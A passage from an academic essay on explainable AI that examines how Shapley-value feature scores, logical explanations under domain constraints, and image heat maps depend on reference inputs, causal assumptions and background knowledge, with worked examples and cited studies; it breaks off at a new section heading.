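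The moderate position holds fully for world-directed explanations. A highlight can at most suggest what to investigate, and on Boge and Mosig's account the resulting hypothesis still needs testing. Domain knowledge is necessary here but not sufficient, as the story about bacteria and glucose shows.

Swartout's question, whether a program's behaviour is medically reasonable, doesn't fit either of the two things that explanations usually address. It is about the model, but the standard for answering it comes from the domain. A good record on past patients can be grounds for trusting a model, but a doctor can't tell from that record whether the model's reasons are sound, or whether they will still apply to a patient unlike those in the record.

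## Reference values and causal assumptions in feature scores

The scores 2.5 and 1.5 for the hospital model f = 2a + b + ab depend on the reference input (0,0), which somebody had to choose. If the reference input is (1,0) instead, the scores become 0 and 2, even though the model and the patient are the same.

The new reference patient takes insulin but has no diabetes diagnosis, and the model gives that patient a rating of 2. The scores must now account for a difference of 4 − 2 = 2. Both patients take insulin, so a contributes nothing and b gets the whole difference.

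| Reference input | Score of a (insulin) | Score of b (diagnosis) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Why 4 and not 0, like a patient with neither? |
| (1,0) | 0 | 2 | Why 4 and not 2, like a patient on insulin with no diagnosis? |
| (0,1) | 3 | 0 | Why 4 and not 1, like a diabetic who takes no insulin? |

All three pairs of scores are correct answers to different contrastive questions. The 0 for insulin means that insulin does not distinguish this patient from the reference patient. The model still uses insulin, since the diagnosis adds 2 rather than 1 to this patient's rating only because the patient takes it. The formula does not favour one comparison over another, so whoever is asking has to choose.

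### Choosing a reference input

Many implementations use zero as the reference value, and whether that makes sense depends on what zero means in the model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to models of physical processes. In its model of heat flow, zero means no heat. In its model of fluid seeping through a porous material, a permeability of zero blocks the fluid, so a region meant to be "missing" acts as a barrier. The paper recommends using the mean in such cases and always reporting the reference input with the scores. Switching between zero and the mean made no meaningful difference to its measure of faithfulness. A faithfulness test may therefore not help in choosing a reference value, since scores can be faithful to the model with either one.

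In image classification, the choice of reference can matter a great deal. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's derivatives along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input. (On the hospital formula it gives the same scores as the table above.) *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested it on 500 photographs, using a benchmark on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the reference, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method varied much less, between 0.31 and 0.35. This robustness is useful, but a steady benchmark score does not show that the feature scores mean the same thing under all three references.

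Another option, which *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, is to average over many reference inputs. If half the reference patients are (0,0) and half are (0,1), the hospital scores become 2.75 and 0.75. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single reference patient, but someone still has to choose which patients to include. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a reference of zero. The physicists could choose this reference because they knew which events counted as background.

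Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a rule that needs no such expertise. They argue that a good reference input lies on the model's decision boundary, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the input being explained. Their algorithm starts from an example and repeatedly steps towards whichever of two classes the model currently gives the lower probability, until both classes have a probability of one half. They tested it on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. In these tests, a reference input that met the conditions gave only positive scores, while one outside the data or chosen at random gave a mixture of positive and negative scores.

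The positive scores are weak evidence for the rule, because the shortest route from the boundary to the input runs in the direction in which the model's output rises, so each feature's change tends to raise the output. The rule also suits continuous measurements better than yes-or-no features, where there may be no possible patient about whom the model is undecided. Still, it shows that someone can pick a sensible reference input using only the model and its training data. But the resulting scores explain why the model chose this class rather than being undecided, which may not be what a doctor wanted to know.

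### When two features carry the same information

The Shapley calculation also needs a rule for filling in missing features, and when features are correlated the rule can change the scores completely. Suppose a hospital records insulin use twice, in the pharmacy's system (a) and in the ward's (b). The two entries always agree, and each is 1 for half the patients. The model reads only the pharmacy's entry, so f = a. This is essentially an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For a patient with a = b = 1, the expected output depends on which entries are known:

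| Known entries | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing feature using patients who match on the known features. If b is 1, a must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.25.

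Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values fill in a missing feature with values from all patients, regardless of the known features. Fixing b at 1 therefore doesn't change the values used for a, and the expected output stays at 0.5. Entry a scores 0.5 and entry b scores 0.

The interventional scores measure how much the program's output depends on an entry, while the conditional scores measure how much learning that entry changes what one should expect the output to be. Two more models, f = b and f = (a + b)/2, illustrate the difference. All three models give identical outputs for every patient the hospital will ever see, and all three get conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25. Their interventional scores are 0.5 and 0 for the model that reads a, 0 and 0.5 for the one that reads b, and 0.25 each for the average. Only the interventional scores show which entry the program reads, because they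 are computed by running it on hypothetical patients whose two entries disagree, although no such patient exists.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated them by treating the features as independent, which in effect gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this version is the right definition. To support this, they tested both versions on linear models, taking the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional scores were closer. But for a linear model that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the test mainly shows how accurately each package estimates a target that Janzing and colleagues had already chosen.

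*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. For loan applicants who want to know why a model rejected them, it favors interventional scores, which were a better guide to changing the model's prediction. For researchers searching biological data for the true causes of an outcome, conditional scores found more of the true features when the model was sparse, meaning it relied on few features. Interventional scores also found more of them once the model spread its weight over correlated features. So the best score for a scientific purpose can depend on how the model was built as well as on the subject matter.

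The choice may matter less to the people who use the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that represent a missing feature differently. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, although explanations made them more confident. The study was blinded and every version was displayed the same way, so participants could not tell which version had produced a score. This may partly explain why no version improved accuracy.

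### Adding causes to the value function

Neither version takes into account why two features are correlated. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function so that it does. For a set S of known features, they define

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The symbol "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the features to these values in the world, rather than observing that they have them. Editing the ward's record is one way to set a feature. If the pharmacy's system copies from the ward's, changing b to 1 also changes a to 1, and the model's output changes with it. If the ward's system copies from the pharmacy's, changing b does not change a.

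The full set of causal relationships is rarely known, so Heskes and colleagues ask for less. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, with causes before effects.
2. For each group of correlated features, the user states whether a hidden common cause makes them correlated or whether they influence one another.
3. For each set S, the software fixes the features in S and draws values for the rest, group by group. Each draw depends on the groups that come earlier. Within a group it also depends on the fixed features if the features influence one another, but not if they share a hidden cause.
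4. The software averages the model's outputs over many draws and puts the averages into the usual Shapley formula.

The software cannot work out the first two steps from the model. *shapr* (2025), which describes an R and Python package that includes this method, also has the user specify the ordering and the hidden causes.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming a causal order of long-term trend, then season, then weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores attributed them to both temperature and season, and differed between the two days. This seems right, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

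The only domain knowledge involved is that seasons change the weather and not the reverse. But the model does not contain this knowledge, and a correlation between the two would look the same in either direction. Heskes and colleagues argue that their scores fit the way people explain things, by comparing what happened with what would be normal. They had not tested this on users, and recommended that it be tested.

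### Adding causes to the order

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function and instead uses causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features enter. It gives weight only to orders in which known causes enter before their effects. Features with no known causal relationship can still enter in either order.

This means giving up the symmetry axiom, under which two features that are equally informative about the output must get equal scores. Frye and colleagues think the axiom is often undesirable. If one feature fully determines another, a user may want all the credit to go to the cause. In the insulin example, suppose the pharmacy copies its entry from the ward. Entry b must then enter first, so it scores 0.5 and a scores 0, even though the model never reads b. This is plainly wrong as a description of how the program works, but it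 is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to know where the information came from.

Frye and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to enter the calculation before marital status, education, occupation and the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The ordinary value was small because the model could get much of the same information from marital status, occupation and hours worked.

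Reversing the order can help test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which women mostly applied to the more competitive department, so the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women without treating anyone differently because of gender. When department entered before gender, gender scored zero. In a second simulation, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and gender got a nonzero score. The test works only if choice of department is a fair reason for unequal admission rates, which is a moral or legal judgement that can't be derived from the model or a causal graph.

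Sometimes the order is obvious. For one-second recordings of brain activity, Frye and colleagues used only the fact that earlier moments come before later ones, which requires no knowledge of neurology. The asymmetric scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 of 178 time steps, because the later steps added little information beyond the earlier ones.

### When the causal assumptions are wrong

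The duplicated insulin record shows how much depends on these assumptions. The model is f = a throughout, and the patient has a = b = 1. Only the assumed reason for the agreement between the entries changes:

| Why the entries agree | Causal Shapley values (a, b) | Asymmetric Shapley values (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| The ward copies from the pharmacy | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| The pharmacy copies from the ward | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
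| Both copy from a third record | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Each system updates the other | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If the user gets the direction of copying wrong, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to the wrong entry. Checking the sum won't reveal the mistake, because every pair in the table adds up to 0.5, the difference between this patient's output and the average. Past data won't reveal it either, because the two entries match for every patient regardless of which is copied from the other. To find the direction, someone has to know how the records are made, or change one entry and see whether the other changes too.

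Asymmetric values can also change sharply when the causal assumption is irrelevant. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. For an output of 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. When the user declares that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second. The symmetric causal values stay at 1/4, which is a good reason to prefer them when the causal order is doubtful.

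Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel out the benefits of their method, and they want a domain expert to check those relationships first. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reports that its related method is also sensitive to errors in the graph. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial safeguard by adding adjustable weights that make a feature tend to enter earlier or later. A user can vary one weight to see how much the scores move. But the paper also proves that no choice of weights can remove or reverse a causal link the user has specified, so varying them can show that a score is fragile but can't uncover a link that points the wrong way.

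Causal graphs can come from experts, but algorithms can sometimes recover them from data. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) generated 3,000 random linear systems and used an algorithm to recover the causal graphs from the data, with no prior knowledge of their structure. The algorithm relies on linear relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve, and somebody has to judge whether these conditions are plausible for real data. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding a valid graph is generally difficult and often requires expert knowledge.

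### Whether the model can be explained without any of this

Janzing and colleagues reply that explaining the model does not require answering these causal questions. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the program. A programmer can change one number without changing the others, even if the real features would change together. Interventional scores require only the causal knowledge that the numbers cause the output. On this view, it does not matter whether the ward copies from the pharmacy, because the program reads a and does not read b.

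This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the view that every feature score needs domain knowledge. Heskes and colleagues object that interventional scores can show only direct effects and so leave out root causes such as the season. But that is a fault only if the reader wants to know how a change in the world would alter the prediction. A loan applicant might well want to know this, since a new job could change several entries on the application at once. Although this question is still about the model's output, answering it requires knowing how jobs, income and savings affect one another.

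Janzing and colleagues concede that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should have been instead. Interventional scores therefore still need a reference input or a reference population, which the model does not contain, even if a programmer can choose one without domain knowledge.

They also concede, in a footnote, that the output they are explaining is a property of the system, not of the outside world. An example from Martin and Haufe shows how much that leaves out. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and a good model uses the size of the meal to correct the glucose reading, much as the earlier model used age to correct blood pressure. Their simplified formula gives an expected reading of 125 for both a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate and a diabetic who ate nothing. The model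 therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when breakfast was large, and a negative interventional score for carbohydrate correctly reflects this.

A reader has to know that diabetes and a big breakfast both raise glucose, and that one breakfast does not affect whether someone has diabetes, to avoid concluding that a big breakfast protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe build this knowledge into a version of Shapley values that measures each feature's relevance to the disease itself, which gives carbohydrate a score of zero. They calculate that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrate a negative score, because those values explain the model's prediction. Even with the correct causal graph, someone has to decide whether the score should describe the model or the disease.

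## Domain constraints in logical explanations

Some explanations of a model contain no scores, so they need no reference input. Suppose the hospital calls back every patient whom its model f = 2a + b + ab rates above 3. A patient who takes insulin (a = 1) and has a diabetes diagnosis (b = 1) is rated 4 and gets a call. Every other combination gives 2 or less, so only insulin and the diagnosis together guarantee the call.

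An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Leaving out any value in the set would break the guarantee. For this patient the explanation is {insulin, diagnosis}. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls abductive explanations "sufficient reasons".

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction while all other features keep their values. This patient's prediction has two, {insulin} and {diagnosis}, because there would be no call if either value were 0.

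Write p for the input being explained and d(x) for the model's decision on any input x. A set A of features guarantees the prediction if

∀x: (xᵢ = pᵢ for all i in A) → d(x) = d(p),

and changing a set C of features can alter it if

∃x: (xᵢ = pᵢ for all i not in C) and d(x) ≠ d(p).

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Both formulas cover every combination of values, including combinations that no patient has.

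A domain constraint is a rule stating which combinations can occur, for instance that everyone on insulin has a diabetes diagnosis. Under this rule, insulin alone guarantees the call, since the diagnosis comes with it. The contrastive explanation {diagnosis} disappears, because removing only the diagnosis would produce a patient who can't exist. But the rule isn't quite true, because doctors also give insulin to lower dangerously high potassium. A patient without diabetes who gets it for that reason has a rating of 2 and receives no call.

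### Leaving out impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. Circuit designers do the same with inputs that never occur, letting the circuit output whatever makes it simplest. Let K(x) be true when x satisfies the constraints, and d(x) be true when the classifier's decision is positive. To explain a positive decision, Gorji and Rubin explain the formula K → d, which is true on every impossible input. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" shrinks to "drug A". Using "K and d" instead, which counts impossible inputs as negative, gives the longest reasons, because each reason must then also rule out every violation of the constraints.

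Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extended the idea to more kinds of model and to contrastive explanations. They add K to both formulas:

∀x: (xᵢ = pᵢ for all i in A, and K(x)) → d(x) = d(p)

∃x: (xᵢ = pᵢ for all i not in C) and K(x) and d(x) ≠ d(p)

One of their examples is a decision list, a model that applies the first rule that fits. It predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year:

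1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

The model predicts less than $50,000 for a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "not in family". The abductive explanation consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. The first rule doesn't apply because he is separated, and the second applies because of his relationship and sex. If we add the constraint that every man who is "not in family" is separated, his relationship and sex determine his marital status, so the explanation no longer includes marital status.

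The constraint also affects the contrastive explanations. Without it, {marital status} is one of them, since the prediction would change if the man were married. With it, a married man who is "not in family" is impossible. If husbands must also be married, he has to change marital status and relationship together, so one feature has become two. (Changing his sex alone would still alter the prediction.)

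The constraint holds in the six-person table that Yu and colleagues use for illustration, but only one person in that table is "not in family". It is false of people in general, because a man can live alone without ever having married. The shorter explanation still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that such men are not married.

### Why the two kinds change in opposite directions

For abductive explanations, the proof starts without constraints:

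1. Take a set A that guarantees the prediction over all inputs.
2. The possible inputs are among all inputs, so A guarantees the prediction for them too.
3. Some values in A may now be unnecessary. Remove values one at a time for as long as the guarantee holds. The result is an abductive explanation under the constraints, and it is either A or a part of A.

For contrastive explanations, the proof runs the other way:

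1. Take a contrastive explanation C under the constraints. Some possible input differs from p only in C and gets a different prediction.
2. That input still exists when the constraints are lifted, so changing C can still alter the prediction.
3. Remove features from C for as long as this remains true. The result is a contrastive explanation without constraints, and it is either C or a part of C.

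Domain constraints leave fewer inputs to consider. This makes a claim about all inputs easier to satisfy, so the shortest abductive explanation never gets longer. A claim that at least one suitable input exists becomes harder to satisfy, so the shortest contrastive explanation never gets shorter.

A constraint can also remove a contrastive explanation without replacing it with a longer one. Yu and colleagues consider a model that outputs whether a + b + c is odd or even. If all three features are 1, changing any one of them changes the output. Under the constraint a = b, a and b must change together, which never changes the output, so {c} is the only contrastive explanation left.

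### Rules mined from data

Yu and colleagues tested their method on 24 public datasets. They split numeric features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the data. They trained three kinds of model on each version: decision lists, boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and binarized neural networks.

No expert supplied the constraints. A program removed the column to be predicted, treated each remaining feature in turn as the target, and collected if-then rules that held without exception in the training data. It found about 2,000 rules per dataset. On the Adult data, a set of census records for predicting income, the rules changed the average size of the smallest explanations as follows:

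| Model | Abductive, without and with rules | Contrastive, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Binarized neural network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |

The gain was smaller for boosted trees on lending data, where abductive explanations shrank from 1.99 to 1.80 features, while contrastive ones grew from 1.00 to 2.04.

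The team also used the rules to check LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a tool that explains predictions with short if-then rules. For LIME and SHAP they took the features whose scores supported the prediction. They counted an explanation as correct if fixing its features guaranteed the prediction. The percentages of correct explanations, without and with the rules, were:

| Method | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized neural network |
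|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 → 31 | 38 → 61 | 8 → 48 |
| SHAP | 49 → 92 | 73 → 94 | 59 → 95 |
| Anchor | 24 → 74 | 14 → 73 | 7 → 70 |

The rules changed only how the explanations were tested. If the rules are right, many of the counterexamples to these explanations were inputs that can't occur. But the test is an odd one for LIME and SHAP, which don't guarantee that the features they highlight are enough to produce the prediction. For example, a score of 2.5 for insulin doesn't mean that insulin is enough to get a patient called back. A method can also do well on the test by including many features, and most of the correct explanations included more than they needed.

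More rules make explanations shorter. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) mined rules from 13 datasets and used them "as if they were true pieces of knowledge". For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the rules reduced explanation size by between 0% and 96.7%. On a divorce dataset, the reduction was 9.5% with up to 100 rules and 82.6% with up to 100,000. The training set for that dataset had only 119 rows, so many of those rules may well be coincidences.

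### Reasons that the model does not use

Yu and colleagues give another example that raises a more basic problem. A model takes a majority vote among three yes-or-no features, so it outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are 1. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, it outputs 1. Without constraints, the only abductive explanation is {a = 1, b = 1}. But if a and b must both be 1 whenever c is 0, then c = 0 guarantees an output of 1 by itself, so it counts as an abductive explanation.

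Inside the model, however, c = 0 counts against that output. Anyone who learns only that c is 0 can predict the output with certainty, but this fact did not help produce the output, so it is a mistake to treat it as the reason for the output.

Gorji and Rubin's tic-tac-toe example is similarly odd. A decision tree predicts whether X has won, and on one board X has filled the top row. Once the constraints include the rules of play, one sufficient reason for predicting a win is that three particular squares are empty and O has the bottom right corner. This reason doesn't mention any X, but it is sound, because Gorji and Rubin verify that such a finished game could not be a win for O or a draw.

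These results follow from Gorji and Rubin's explicit requirement that reasons not depend on what a classifier does with impossible inputs. In the earlier hospital example, two systems record insulin use and their entries always agree. One program reads the pharmacy's entry, another reads the ward's, and a third averages them. Under this constraint, all three programs have the same abductive explanations, and either entry alone is enough to explain the output. These explanations suit a reader who only wants to know which patients get which outputs, but an engineer can't use them to find out which entry a program reads, because the constraint excludes the inputs where the entries differ.

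### Choosing the broadest reason

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call an explanation superfluous if it guarantees the output only because of a link between features. The number of such explanations can be very large. In an example adapted from the paper, a model uses only the last of 11 features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are. If all 11 are 1, any five of the first ten guarantee the output, which gives 252 superfluous explanations that don't contain the feature the model uses.

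Their remedy is to reject an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example, the last feature on its own covers everything that the 252 sets cover, so only that explanation remains. The remedy also works for the majority vote. Under the constraint, a = 1 is enough and covers three possible inputs, including the only one that c = 0 covers, so c = 0 is rejected.

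Coverage measures how widely an explanation applies, not whether the model uses it. Suppose an alarm sounds when a smoke sensor or a heat sensor is triggered, and a panel light comes on in exactly those cases. Smoke then sets off the alarm when there is no heat. "The light is on" covers every possible alarm, while "there is smoke" covers only some. The coverage test therefore keeps the light and rejects the smoke, even though the light plays no part in triggering the alarm. Excluding such explanations requires inspecting the model; constraints on the inputs are not enough.

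The coverage test also takes a lot of computation. Checking that a set guarantees a prediction is already co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes the claim, but no known method confirms it quickly in every case. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking coverage as well is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still, because each rival explanation needs its own search. Checking only a sample of inputs avoids this computation, but then explanations of opposite predictions may apply to the same case. For example, a mouse is classified as a mammal because it gives milk and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

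Even without the coverage test, constraints can make explanations harder to compute. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding one abductive explanation for a decision tree is quick without constraints but NP-hard with arbitrary ones, even for a tree with a single test. It is quick again if the constraints have a simple form, such as "an income above $40,000 is also above $30,000".

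In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) replace the written rules K with a second model that detects inputs unlike the training data. They prove that this detector largely determines how hard the explanation is to compute. For example, a small decision tree may be enough to tell images of 0 from images of 1, but recognising every image that is neither may take a large neural network.

Another approach gives up the absolute guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that need only hold with a probability above a threshold, which someone has to choose. These respond to the complaint that absolute guarantees make explanations too long. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) calculates such probabilities from a model of how often different inputs occur. If 98% of patients on insulin have a diabetes diagnosis, insulin makes the model's decision 98%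 likely, without the assumption that every patient on insulin has the diagnosis.

### Whether mined rules are domain knowledge

A mined rule is normally background knowledge, because neither the model nor the input being explained contains it. Whether it is also domain knowledge depends on what makes it true. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues list three sources of constraints, namely the way the data are encoded, the person asking for the explanation, and data mining. Constraints from the encoding involve hardly any knowledge of the subject. For example, Gorji and Rubin explained a decision tree for patients with head injuries under the constraint that each patient falls into exactly one of seven age bands, which takes no medical expertise to know. The *Theories* page in the documentation for PyXAI, a software library that computes such explanations, likewise separates constraints that experts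 supply from those that follow from the type of data, which the library handles automatically.

Mining produces a mix of different kinds of rules. "Husbands are married" is true by definition. "Doctors never prescribe these two drugs together" describes a practice, which a new guideline could change. "Men who are not in a family are separated" holds only by chance in a very small table. All three can hold without exception in the same dataset. Because data show only that a combination has not occurred, domain knowledge is needed to determine whether it could.

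More data help but do not fully solve the problem. Yu and colleagues say their approach makes sense if the data are extensive and trustworthy, and they suggest discarding rules that do badly on new data. Their rules were 99.1% accurate on average on held-out cases. With about 2,000 rules, this means that a new case breaks nearly 20 of them on average, though unusual cases probably account for most of the violations.

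Explanations can go badly wrong for those unusual patients, whose predictions may be the ones a doctor most wants explained. A patient who receives insulin for high potassium and has no diabetes breaks the rule that insulin implies a diabetes diagnosis, so no input allowed by the rule matches this patient. The formula then holds only because there are no counterexamples, and it would equally "guarantee" a call and no call. The 2025 experiments with mined rules left out every test case that broke a rule, so the reported savings do not cover such patients.

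A constraint limits which combinations of feature values can occur, but even a true constraint doesn't show how changing one feature would affect another, as a causal graph is meant to. A contrastive explanation under constraints describes a possible person who gets a different prediction, but the patient or loan applicant may not be able to become that person.

### Whether shorter explanations explain more

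Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness, and write that shorter explanations are "presumably easier to interpret by humans". They measured length but did not test understanding. A shorter explanation may also be better if it applies to more cases, but not every shorter explanation does. In the income example, every possible man who is "not in family" is also separated, so the two-feature explanation covers the same possible people as the three-feature one.

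Sometimes the shorter explanation covers fewer cases. For one patient in the head-injury data, the constraint allowed the age part of the explanation to be shortened from "not in band 6 and not in band 7" to "in band 1". The shorter version has one fewer condition but excludes patients in bands 2 to 5, whom the longer one covers. Gorji and Rubin return both, and say that choosing between them requires a further assumption about whether brevity or generality matters more.

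The shorter income explanation mentions only sex and relationship, so it also hides the model's first test, which is whether the person is married. The guarantee still depends on marital status, but the constraint now supplies that premise implicitly. Readers who already know the constraint lose only a needless detail, while others are missing a step in the argument.

Yu and colleagues partly solve this by reporting the rules that an explanation relies on. Their program removes one rule at a time and checks whether the guarantee still holds. If it does, the program discards the rule. Otherwise, it keeps the rule and shows it to the user. The explanation is about as long as before, but the user can see that it depends on all such men being separated, and can object that some of them never married.

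## Translating highlighted inputs into domain concepts

The man in the income example can object to a rule about separated men because every feature in his record has a name, but a photograph's features are unnamed pixels. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a classifier that labels a picture of a 20-year-old "young adult". A heat map, which colours each pixel by its attribution score, highlights the person's teeth. The classifier may have based the label on the whiteness of the teeth or on the smile, and the map looks the same in both cases.

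Whether the classifier used "white teeth" or "smile" is a fact about the classifier, but a person has to supply both concepts. Even an explanation that aims only to describe the model may therefore need background knowledge when the inputs have no names.

### What people learn from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and compared six attribution methods on three tasks:

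- Huskies and wolves. The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal.
- Leaves from two plant families. Overall shape does not separate the families, so participants had to notice details such as veins and edges.
- Kit foxes and red foxes. The classifier often confused the two, and half of the images in the test were ones it had got wrong.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's output and a heat map, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heat maps. A baseline group never saw heat maps. A control group saw maps computed from the image alone, which contained no information about the classifier. The utility score divides a group's accuracy by the baseline group's, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

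| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Least useful attribution method | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Most useful attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the last husky round, people who had seen the best maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% in the baseline group. On the foxes, no method beat the baseline group, which got only 58.8% right in the last round.

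Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the failure, and only one fit the results, which was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A map that highlights the ears of both foxes doesn't show whether the classifier responds to pointed ears or to narrow ones. As the paper puts it, attribution methods show "where" to look but not "what" matters there. Neither differences in faithfulness nor the visual complexity of the maps accounted for the failure. On the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by a standard measure.

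This account is plausible, but it is based on a correlation across only three tasks, and the fox task differs from the others in more than one way. The classifier's mistakes may not follow any rule a person could learn from 15 images.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran the same three tasks with CRAFT, a method that tries to show what a network detects in an image. CRAFT cuts images into crops, records the network's activations (its internal numbers) for each crop, and breaks them down into a few recurring patterns. It then shows the user the crops in which each pattern is strongest. When a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential patterns were strongest in crops of dirt and of ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

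CRAFT scored 1.53 on the huskies and 1.15 on the leaves, better than every heat map, but only 0.87 on the foxes. Concepts helped most where heat maps already worked, and did not help on the fox task, which had suggested that concepts were missing. CRAFT may have failed to isolate the shape of the ears. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also considers the possibility that the models are the problem and may need training to use strategies closer to human ones. If a classifier tells foxes apart by a pattern that no person would pick out, no familiar concept will describe it.

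### Checking what a highlight means

People usually decide for themselves what a highlighted region represents. A doctor who sees a heat map highlighting fat deposits in a liver may conclude that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) say in *Semantic Match* that an explanation has a semantic match when it means what its reader takes it to mean. They reproduce an example in which an attribution method was applied to a picture of a dog and gave nearly the same heat map for the correct label and for an absurd one. Anyone who saw only the map for the correct label would probably have concluded that the network recognised the dog's face.

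They think this problem is mostly absent from tabular data. A systolic blood pressure of 180 is meaningful by itself, so a score for blood pressure clearly refers to blood pressure. They are right about what the score refers to, but that doesn't show whether the feature is a cause.

For images, they propose that the reader state a hypothesis, such as "this map highlights the tail", and then check whether all the inputs that produce similar maps fit the hypothesis and whether all the inputs that fit the hypothesis produce similar maps.

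Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, turned this into a working test. They pick a map that fits the hypothesis, measure how far the other maps are from it, and check whether those distances separate the maps that fit from the ones that don't. In one experiment, a network judged with 91.5% accuracy whether the only red rectangle in an image was big or small compared with the others. Only the red rectangle, the largest and the smallest should affect the answer, but together they generally received less than half of the total SHAP attribution. The team concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations, though they acknowledge that this follows only if the SHAP scores are faithful.

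The test also exposed a reading-comprehension model trained on passages whose answer was always in the first sentence. The first sentence received roughly half of this model's attribution much more consistently than it did for a model trained on varied passages.

These are useful checks on wishful reading. However, the image and text hypotheses all concern how much of the score falls inside a particular box or sentence, which is still a question of "where". White teeth and a smile occupy the same box, so these hypotheses can't separate them. To do that, someone would first have to suspect that whiteness matters, then collect pictures of smiling people with stained teeth.

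### Testing a concept of one's own

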